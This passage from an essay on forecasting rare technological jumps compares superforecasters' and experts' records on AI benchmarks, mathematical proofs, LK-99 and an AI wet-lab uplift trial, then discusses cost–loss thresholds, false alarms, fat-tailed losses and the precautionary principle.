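The same people made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

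The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This helps explain why the two groups' overall scores were almost the same. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Well-educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

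Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned either unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly.

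The no-change rule scores well on a list of unlikely events because most of them don't happen, but it can never predict the ones that do, so it is of limited use to someone worried about jumps. The trend rule is a more useful benchmark. If a panel cannot beat a line drawn through past data, it needs a specific reason to depart from that line, such as a new method or a threshold that the technology is about to cross.

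The organisers also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions that had resolved and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100.

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the results fell in "the far right tail" of what AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt, who drew on knowledge of machine learning, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated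 progress.

This is evidence that subject knowledge helped in forecasting AI benchmarks in those years. It may have let researchers see sooner that a past trend no longer held. But the hydrogen and carbon-capture results show that subject knowledge does not make experts better at forecasting technology in general.

### Two forecasts of olympiad gold

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected fairly smooth progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected sharper jumps, also disagreed publicly about the olympiad. In late 2021, Christiano put the probability that an AI system would be capable of winning a gold medal by the 2025 contest at less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent. Christiano recorded both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

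In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given a gold result a probability of 16%, and Christiano had given it 8%. Christiano had proposed in advance that Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit if it happened, which means doubling the odds that Yudkowsky's general view was the better one, because Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high. If no system had reached gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and he would have earned about an eighth of a bit.

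Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in one of the contests. In 2025 the two systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. So only one of the two contest outcomes he gave a low probability happened.

A similar calculation is possible for the tournament's forecasts, in which the experts gave gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If one of the two numbers was right, a reader who had considered the groups equally reliable should raise the chance that it was the experts' from 50 to 79 percent. That shift is useful but far from conclusive, and the experts also thought gold was unlikely.

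Gold in 2025 was less sudden than the 2022 forecasts suggest. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of that year's gold threshold, although they took longer on some problems than the contest allows human competitors. After that result, forecasters had good reason to give a high probability. The XPT forecasts had closed almost two years earlier, so participants could not take the result into account. They underestimated several years of progress rather than failing to foresee a jump in the final year.

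### Ten percent for a Millennium Prize Problem

LEAP surveyed experts on the Millennium problems in August and September 2025, shortly after the olympiad result. Their median forecast was 10 percent for 2027, 20 percent for 2030 and 60 percent for 2040. LEAP reports that superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but that individual experts disagreed widely. For 2027, a quarter of the experts said 3 percent or less, and a tenth said 44.5 percent or more.

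Two proofs followed within 15 months. OpenAI's model produced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, and Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On 21 November, two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof.

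The advance that the median expert had given a 10 percent chance therefore happened more than a year before the deadline. The LEAP question had still not clearly resolved as of early December 2026, because its answer depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) calls the Navier-Stokes problem "apparently" settled and the institute's evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". In its December statement on the Riemann hypothesis, the institute acknowledges that it wrote its rules when computer-checked proofs were much less developed, but says the principles behind them remain valid. Those principles include broad acceptance based on understanding, and 17 million lines of code do not provide that understanding by themselves.

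If the question requires an official award, the answer for 2027 will be No, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* (2022) require a two-year wait after publication. Even if the solutions had been published when they were announced, the earliest possible award dates would be September 2028 for Navier–Stokes and November 2028 for the Riemann hypothesis. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted the Riemann proof on a personal website, so the wait for that prize has probably not started.

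If a credible report from the institute is enough, the answer could become Yes by the end of 2027, or the organisers could decide that it is already Yes. For 2030, the answer could still be Yes under either interpretation.

The scores will depend on this ruling. If it is No for 2027, someone who said 2 percent will score better than someone who said 10, and both will score better than the experts who expected AI to succeed. A score table based only on the official answer would then give good scores to the people who were most wrong about the technology as well as those who had read the rules.

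Dan Mayland had read the rules, and Mayland's 2 percent for 2027 reflected the two-year rule rather than an estimate of what AI could do. For 2030 Mayland gave 40 percent, about twice the median of the experts and superforecasters. Under the same reading of the rules, a Yes by the end of 2030 requires publication by the end of 2028, so Mayland must have seen at least a 40 percent chance that a solution would appear by then. If that chance was spread evenly over the period, it implies at least 14 percent by November 2026.

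Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had influenced the forecast most. In January 2025 Hassabis said the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to judge whether the statement was a serious estimate or publicity, and thought other forecasters had given it too little weight. When asked how the forecast might fail, Mayland thought it was more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.

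Hassabis named the right problem and missed the date by about two months, though a rival company, OpenAI, produced the proof. Many LEAP participants with high forecasts had cited his statement. One participant with the opposite view cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. OpenAI announced its proof 15 months later. An insider's claim that gives a date for work in progress is better evidence than a general opinion about the field, but this case does not show that company leaders are reliable in general.

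Some participants also justified low forecasts by arguing that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs and that current AI could only apply known techniques. Alpöge's account of Claude's contribution and an AI-generated Navier–Stokes proof are hard to reconcile with that argument as a forecast for the following year or two. Participants who gave low forecasts because of the institute's timetable may still be right about the official answer.

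A similar complication affected Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, where people bet play money on who would produce the first proof. The rules required peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, so traders also had to allow for the speed of mathematical publishing. Before the announcement, the price for a collaboration between people and AI was 8 percent at one point and 20 percent at another, and the price for AI alone was 3 percent both times. The market had about 20 traders, so it is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

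### A superconductor that wasn't

In July 2023 a team in South Korea posted papers claiming that a lead-based material, LK-99, conducted electricity without resistance at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 400 kelvins (127 °C). The record at ordinary pressure was about 135 kelvins. At the rate the record was rising before ceramic superconductors, an increase that large would have taken about 650 years. Had the claim been true, the jump would have been one of the largest in any technology.

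Within days, laboratories around the world were trying to make the material, and videos of small floating fragments spread online. Prediction market prices for a successful replication climbed well above 10 percent, then collapsed in August as laboratories failed to reproduce the effect. Researchers traced the sharp fall in resistance to an impurity, copper sulfide, and found that ordinary magnetism could explain the floating. A team in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of the material and found that they were insulators.

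The market's high prices may have been reasonable, since on average four out of five claims given a 20 percent chance should fail. But similar claims had a poor record. In 2022 *Nature* had retracted another group's paper reporting room-temperature superconductivity under very high pressure, and it retracted a second paper from the same laboratory in November 2023. Videos of floating fragments also made it easy to imagine that the claim was true, which tends to raise people's estimates of its probability.

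LK-99 differs from the other cases because the question was whether a discovery had already happened, so new evidence could settle it within weeks. Someone deciding whether to rewrite a five-year energy plan had little reason to act on the peak price, because waiting a month would do almost no harm.

### AI in the wet lab

Forecasters also expected too much of AI in a trial of practical biology. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices little instruction and eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several large language models available in summer 2025. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

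In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the wet lab results before they were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

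The median forecast of 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant difference.

The percentages correspond to about five successes in the group without AI and four in the group with it. Four is few enough to reject the forecasts for the group with AI. If the true success rate had been 16 percent, as superforecasters expected, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about 0.4 percent. But the trial cannot show that AI made no difference, because with a true success rate of 10 percent, four or fewer people would succeed about one time in ten.

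Virologists knew the most about the work and made the largest errors, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. Parry and colleagues warn that small samples make the size of the differences between groups uncertain, but they consider the ordering robust because it held in more than three quarters of the random resamples they drew from the data. Written tests and mathematics benchmarks give AI systems all the information they need in writing, while a novice in a laboratory also has to handle cells and notice when something has gone wrong. Forecasters who had learned from the benchmarks that AI does better than people expect may have wrongly applied that lesson to laboratory work.

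After seeing the results, the participants predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts are close to the result they had just seen, so a trial with newer models could easily surprise them in the other direction.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

A survey by AI Digest gives a more favourable picture of AI forecasting. Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would develop that year, and Epoch AI later helped review their answers.

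| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
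| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, but the one for software was too high. The median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than one percentage point, even though the best score rose twentyfold in a year. However, many participants had help because OpenAI announced its model o3, which had already scored about 24 percent, while the survey was open.

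Respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They did better than the participants in the XPT, which had asked people in 2022 to look almost three years ahead. The one-year horizon and a clear recent trend probably mattered more than the respondents' optimism about AI, since those with longer timelines did about as well on the benchmarks as those with shorter ones.

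The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. Many respondents also assumed revenue would keep growing two to three times a year. Even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models would help people without expert knowledge of biology, and points to another study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same error. The wet-lab trial measured what novices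 could do in the lab, so the findings do not directly contradict each other.

Benjamin Todd drew a stronger conclusion in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The XPT's AI questions and the 2025 revenue figures fit his conclusion, but the wet-lab trial and the 2025 software benchmark do not.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it considers the loudest claims about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of them. It judged one correct, the prediction of olympiad gold, and four as failures, including Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

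The ledger and the AI Digest survey can both be right. Someone who picks widely publicized predictions will mostly find people who promised too much, but those people have little effect on the median of a large survey. Deadlines also matter, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a failure. The survey is more relevant to someone using a 1 percent forecast, because such forecasts are often medians too. But its questions concern rates of progress or events with middling probabilities, so it provides little evidence about how often events forecast at 1 percent happen.

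### Misses with a common cause

Adding up the AI surprises exaggerates the case against superforecasters' low forecasts, because the outcomes were not independent. If the four AI questions in the XPT had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have given all four outcomes together one chance in about 32,000, and the experts' would have given them one in 500. The results would then favour the experts by a factor of about 65.

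But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022. If that dependence had been complete, olympiad gold would always have come with the three high benchmark scores. Each group would then have given the combination the same probability as olympiad gold alone, which was 8.6 percent for the experts and 2.3 percent for the other group. The evidence for the experts would shrink to a factor of 3.7. The right figure lies somewhere between 3.7 and 65, and finding it requires knowing how the participants thought the four questions were related.

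Steinhardt's results, the revenue figures and the Millennium proofs have the same cause. Companies spent far more on computing power, and new training methods improved mathematical reasoning. Someone who missed that development in 2022 would get dozens of later questions wrong because of one mistake. Each new AI surprise therefore adds less evidence than the one before, unless it shows that forecasters failed to correct themselves after the earlier ones. The superforecasters in Steinhardt's second year again expected too little progress, which is stronger evidence against their method than several misses from a single survey would be.

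The climate forecasts, which the same forecasters made in the same months, are a check on the general rule that technology moves faster than people expect. Applying that rule would have made the hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts even worse. These two cases may also share a cause, such as expensive electricity or slow investment, so they are not two independent tests either. The XPT's resolved technology questions therefore provide perhaps two or three independent tests in total.

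A reader can reasonably raise a superforecaster's low probability for an AI advance several years away, especially in fields like mathematics and code, where computers can check the results. Evidence is lacking for a similar adjustment to forecasts about materials or energy.

### The forecasts nobody remembers

Success also affects which forecasts people discuss. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) was one of many reports on the Riemann proof. Nobody wrote such an article about Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025*. It gave an AI-assisted solution a 2 percent chance each for the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, and 1 percent each for three other problems. Together, these probabilities implied an expected 0.07 solutions during 2025, and there were none.

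The question by clearthis and Caracoa, which at one point had a median of 0.8 percent, ended the same way. So did a similar Manifold market with a June 2025 deadline. These non-events belong in the record with the 2026 proofs, but they add only a little support for the low forecasts because all of these questions were about almost the same thing.

Of the five problems priced in 2025, the two that traders considered most likely to be solved were the two that were solved in the following year. Picking both by chance would happen one time in ten. This weakly suggests that the traders could tell which problems were more likely to be solved, even when they thought each was unlikely to be.

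A 2 percent forecast isn't necessarily wrong if the event happens. If someone makes 20 independent forecasts of 2 percent and all the probabilities are correct, there is still a 33 percent chance that at least one of the events will happen. To fault the forecaster, a reader needs either the rest of the forecaster's record or a higher forecast that someone else made beforehand. The olympiad question has both, so it is more informative than Fermi's 10 percent estimate or Rutherford's "moonshine" remark.

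The same tournament, the XPT, also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Both forecasts date from October 2022, so if Bostrom does affirm it, much of the superforecasters' error will be the same one already seen in the olympiad forecasts.

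## Deciding whether a small probability justifies action

When one group of forecasters tells an official 1 percent and another says 9 percent, the official usually has to decide whether to act before anyone knows which group's estimate was better. Whether the difference matters depends on how much a precaution costs and how much loss it would prevent.

### The cost–loss rule

Meteorologists have weighed costs against losses in this way since the 1920s. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the simplest version. A precaution costs C whether or not the event happens. Without it, the event causes a loss L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Someone who wants the lowest average cost should therefore take the precaution when pL is greater than C, or

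p > C/L.

The threshold probability for acting is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert. If a precaution costs $2 million and would avert a $100 million loss, the threshold is 2 percent. If it would avert only half that loss, the threshold is 4 percent. The table gives costs in millions of dollars.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average cost if p is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
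| No precaution | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Precaution that averts the whole loss | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Precaution that averts half the loss | 52 | 2 | 3.5 |

The probability and the cost must cover the same period. If $2 million buys five years of full protection against a $100 million loss, the precaution is worth taking when the five-year chance of that loss is above 2 percent, or about 0.4 percent a year. If the protection costs $2 million every year, the threshold is 2 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent over five years.

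Thresholds of a few percent are common in routine decisions. Richardson cites studies that put the ratio of cost to loss at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. An airline can therefore reasonably carry extra fuel on a 2 percent chance of bad weather.

A forecast is useful only if it could change what someone does. Richardson shows that users gain most when the ratio of a precaution's cost to the loss it would prevent equals the event's long-run frequency. For heavy rain that fell on about 2 percent of occasions, the benefit went mainly to users with low ratios. By the same reasoning, forecasts of a technological jump with a 1 percent chance of happening are most useful to people whose precautions cost about a hundredth of the loss. Someone whose precaution costs half as much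 as the loss will do nothing whether the forecast is 1 or 9 percent.

The rule assumes that people care only about their average cost. Richardson notes that most people are probably risk-averse, which lowers their thresholds. Suppose a company values equal percentage changes in its wealth equally. If it is worth $1 billion, it should pay $2 million to avoid a $100 million loss when the chance of that loss is above 1.9 percent. If it is worth only $110 million, the loss would nearly ruin it, and its threshold is about 0.8 percent.

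### Using a doubtful number

Suppose an analyst sees a 70 percent chance that a technology faces a fundamental obstacle, in which case the risk of a jump is 0.5 percent. Otherwise the risk is 8 percent. The overall probability is

0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 8% = 2.75%.

This is above the 2 percent threshold, although the likelier of the two values is far below it.

If the choice must be made now and only once, it should rest on the average probability, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. The expected loss from doing nothing is $0.5 million if the obstacle exists and $8 million if it doesn't, or $2.75 million overall. It would be the same if the risk were known to be exactly 2.75 percent. An analyst who used only the more likely value would save $2 million by not acting but accept an expected loss of $2.75 million.

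Averaging the two values as log odds would give 1.2 percent and lead to the wrong decision, because the values come from rival accounts of the technology, exactly one of which is right.

The calculation also shows that the analyst should investigate whether the 8 percent account has more than a 20 percent chance of being right, because acting is worthwhile if it does. Whether the lower risk is 0.5 or 0.3 percent hardly matters. Forecasters' reasons are therefore as useful as their numbers. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers, but easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a decision.

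The spread matters when the decision-maker can wait and learn. If a free test could reveal at once which account is right, the analyst would buy the precaution only in the 8 percent case. The average cost would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2, or $0.95 million, which is $1.05 million less than buying the precaution immediately. The test would be worthless if the risk were known to be exactly 2.75 percent.

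If the test takes a tenth of the forecast period, with no protection in the meantime, the average cost rises to about $1.2 million, which is still less than $2 million. But if the delay also raised the price of the precaution above about $4.7 million, it would be better to act at once.

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) warns against the "delay fallacy", the argument that people should put off deciding because they will know more later. It was written during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a few weeks' delay could make a precaution far less effective. The warning has little force in a case like the LK-99 superconductor claim, which was settled within a month and where waiting did almost no harm.

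Wide disagreement among forecasters does not guarantee that waiting will help. In a later project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, 22 people debated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. One group put it at 25 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. The most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap, so a government that waited until then for the two groups to agree would probably find them still far apart.

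### Preparing for many unlikely events

A precaution with a 2 percent threshold is not worth buying against an event with a 1 percent chance. Buying twenty such precautions against twenty separate events would cost $40 million and avert an expected loss of only $20 million. But if the events are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

Suppose an office could instead pay $10 million for a broad preparation, such as a trained response team, that would avert $60 million of the loss from whichever event happened first. The preparation is worth buying if the probability of at least one event exceeds 10/60, or 16.7 percent, which it narrowly does. If the team could avert the same loss from every event that occurred, the expected saving would rise to $12 million, because the expected number of events is 0.2.

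This result assumes that the twenty events are independent. If a single cause would make all of them happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one is only 1 percent, and a team that could handle just one event would save an expected $0.6 million. Advances in AI often share a cause, so an office gains more from a portfolio that also covers materials, energy and cryptography than from twenty questions about language models.

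Harvard Kennedy School (2026) describes a panel at which Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, made a related argument for a "fail safer" standard in disasters. Under this standard, officials assume that bad events will happen and judge themselves by how much harm they avoid, so 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000 would count as a success. This supports spending on measures that limit damage whatever its source, but the office still has to check that a given measure would work against many kinds of event. A team trained to replace broken encryption, for example, would be little use after an accident in a biology laboratory.

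### The cost of false alarms

Anyone who acts on small probabilities will usually have acted unnecessarily. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the cost–loss rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each give up an hour of work, worth $10, to run to the flock lose $60 in total. A wolf that kills three $200 sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of an attack is above 10 percent, even though up to 90 percent of his alarms could be false. With a 2 percent threshold, up to 98 percent could be false even if every forecast was perfectly calibrated.

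The villagers stopped responding, and that is a cost too. Suppose each false alarm costs F in lost trust and each missed event costs M. The threshold becomes

(C + F)/(L + F + M).

If C is 2, L is 100 and F is 1, the threshold rises from 2 to 3 percent. If missing the event would also destroy trust worth 50, the threshold falls back to 2 percent. A precaution that nobody outside the organisation notices, such as replacing its own software early, puts almost no trust at risk. Loss of trust matters mainly for public warnings and for measures that need other people's cooperation.

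In Roulston and Smith's model, fewer people comply with warnings when the threshold for issuing them is lower. With a cost–loss ratio of 0.01, using the best threshold instead of 1 percent saves the most when users are only slightly intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are almost as common as doubtful ones. The best threshold is then about 30 percent, and it cuts the average cost by more than half. For less tolerant users the best threshold is higher and can reach 60 percent, but the saving is below 5 percent if they receive few confident forecasts. Forecasts of technological jumps seldom reach 30 percent, so an office that adopted such a threshold would almost never warn anyone. Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters publish probabilities and let each user choose a threshold.

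The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured significantly more people in parts of the United States where recent local warnings had more often been false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. A controlled experiment described in Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) gave people advice on when to salt icy roads. Participants trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse decisions when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate, but the false-alarm rate rose only from 64 to 68 percent.

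However, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm rate for tornadoes did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. But tornadoes are familiar, and people can see the damage when one strikes nearby. The public may lose patience sooner with repeated warnings about a technology it has never seen, especially if 98 percent of them are false.

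Missed events can do lasting damage as well. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later reviewers judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano justified although no major eruption followed, while officials who failed to warn people before eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 faced lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of elevated risk, as fire-danger ratings do, instead of as predictions of an eruption. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open. An office that states a 2 percent probability and explains why that justifies the spending has less to explain afterwards than one that predicts a breakthrough.

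### When the size of the loss is unknown

So far L has been a single number. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on extreme risks, argues that this assumption hides most of the danger. He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led research on superforecasters, agreed in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) that yes-or-no bets are a poor guide to real exposures, whose gains and losses vary in size. They have since disagreed publicly about what follows from this.

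In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) compares the expected loss from all outcomes above some level with a simpler estimate, the chance of exceeding that level multiplied by the level. For a bell curve, at a level with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded, the expected loss is only 1.14 times the estimate. But some losses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few extreme cases account for most of the total. If the tail resembles the distribution of land where 20 percent of people own 80 percent of it, the expected loss is more than seven times the estimate.

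This objection applies fully to 1 percent forecasts. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 1 percent chance to "a loss of at least $100 million", and a $2 million precaution would avert the whole loss, however large. If the office treats every such loss as exactly $100 million, the threshold for acting is 2 percent, so it does nothing. But if the average loss above that level is $725 million, as in the land example, the threshold is about 0.28 percent and the precaution is well worth buying.

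A yes-or-no question about whether a technology will jump ahead by at least 100 years of progress doesn't measure how much loss the jump would cause. The ceramic superconductor of 1987 (140 years of progress) and nuclear weapons (about 7,000) would both resolve it as Yes. An office should therefore ask forecasters for both the probability of the event and the average loss if it happens.

Greater uncertainty can lower the probability of an outcome while raising the stakes. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. If its average stays the same and its spread parameter rises from 1 to 2, the chance of an above-average outcome falls from 31 to 16 percent, but the share of the total that comes from such outcomes rises from 69 to 84 percent.

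Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, add that a small error in an event's probability can correspond to an enormous error in its size. For a bell curve, the level with a 0.5 percent chance of being exceeded is only 11 percent further from the average than the level with a 1 percent chance. For a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.5, it is four times as high. They put the index for pandemics and wars well below 1, where the theoretical average loss is infinite. They conclude that skill at yes-or-no forecasting does not help with such risks, and ask whether revising the estimated chance of a conflict from 15 to 17 percent would change any practical decision.

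Under the cost–loss rule, it would change the decisions of people whose thresholds lie between 15 and 17 percent, who may be few. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers give a more telling example in *False Dichotomy Alert*, where they ask what a US president should have done if early signs in the autumn of 2019 had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent. That change crosses most of the thresholds Richardson lists, and Taleb's argument about size makes it more important, because each percentage point carries a larger expected loss when the event is more damaging.

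Tetlock and colleagues see the two research programmes as complementary. Forecasters try to catch more real threats for a given number of false alarms, and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats also raise false alarms in 16 percent of harmless cases, compared with 31 percent for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99 percent of the real threats, superforecasters would have to raise false alarms in 90 percent of harmless cases.

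Those figures come from questions with probabilities between 10 and 90 percent. If they held for 1,000 possible threats of which ten were real, superforecasters who caught five would also raise 158 false alarms. About 3 percent of their alarms would be correct, compared with 1.6 percent for ordinary forecasters, who would raise about twice as many false alarms to catch the same number of threats. But Tetlock and colleagues admit that the advantage should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. How much of it remains at 1 percent is an open question, and for one-in-a-million events nobody could collect enough outcomes within a lifetime to find out.

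### Ruin and the precautionary principle

Taleb's second argument concerns losses from which there is no recovery. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that nobody should take an action that might cause irreversible harm to the whole world until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

Repetition is one reason for caution. A person who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. At one chance in 10,000 a year, the chance of ruin within a century is only 1 percent, but at 1 percent a year it is 63 percent. Repetition is a much stronger reason for caution at 1 percent than at tiny probabilities, provided that people will keep taking the risk. It matters less for an experiment that nobody plans to repeat.

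Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from extinction as infinite because extinction lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every finite benefit. This removes the need to estimate the probability, but it also makes a 1 percent risk of extinction no worse than a one-in-a-trillion risk.

They apply the principle only to ruin that could spread across the world. They exclude nuclear energy, whose possible harm they consider limited and better understood, but apply the principle to genetically modified crops. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo likewise accept that some claims of risk are "frivolous". Tetlock and colleagues reply that separating frivolous claims from serious ones requires a judgement of probability, whether or not anyone writes the number down. Without that judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, from modified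 crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

Tetlock and colleagues are right that Taleb and colleagues do estimate small probabilities. Taleb and colleagues call some natural risks practically zero because the Earth has survived for billions of years, which is an estimate from a track record. But Taleb's side is right that the estimate need not be precise, since a possible loss can be so large that probabilities of 0.5 and 5 percent call for the same precaution.

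Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strict version of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. A ban on a new reactor design might prevent an accident but also prolong the use of coal. If both options carried some risk of an infinite loss, a regulator would still have to compare their probabilities.

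Most defenders of the precautionary principle accept some trade-offs. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of AI research, which many people support despite warnings of catastrophe because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. Stefánsson proves that two natural ways of allowing for trade-offs create problems.

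Regulators who ignore small differences in catastrophic risk can end up with cyclic preferences. Suppose they choose the safer policy when the risks differ by at least one percentage point, and otherwise choose the policy with larger benefits. Policy B is half a point riskier than A and has much larger benefits, so they prefer B to A. Policy C is half a point riskier than B and has larger benefits again, so they prefer C to B. But C is a full point riskier than A, so they must prefer A to C.

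They might instead ignore any catastrophic risk below a fixed level, such as 1 percent. They could then approve twenty technologies with independent risks of 0.9 percent each and face a 16.5 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Stefánsson explains that to avoid this, they would have to simultaneously evaluate every policy they will ever consider, which is impossible.

Both problems arise at ordinary probabilities like 1 percent. They do not refute every form of precaution. Stefánsson's results assume that regulators can at least rank outcomes by likelihood, so they do not cover complete ignorance. A defender of the principle can also reject one of the conditions in the proofs, as the philosopher Daniel Steel does. The cost–loss rule avoids both problems by counting every increase in risk, however small, at its expected cost.

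### Vast stakes and tiny probabilities

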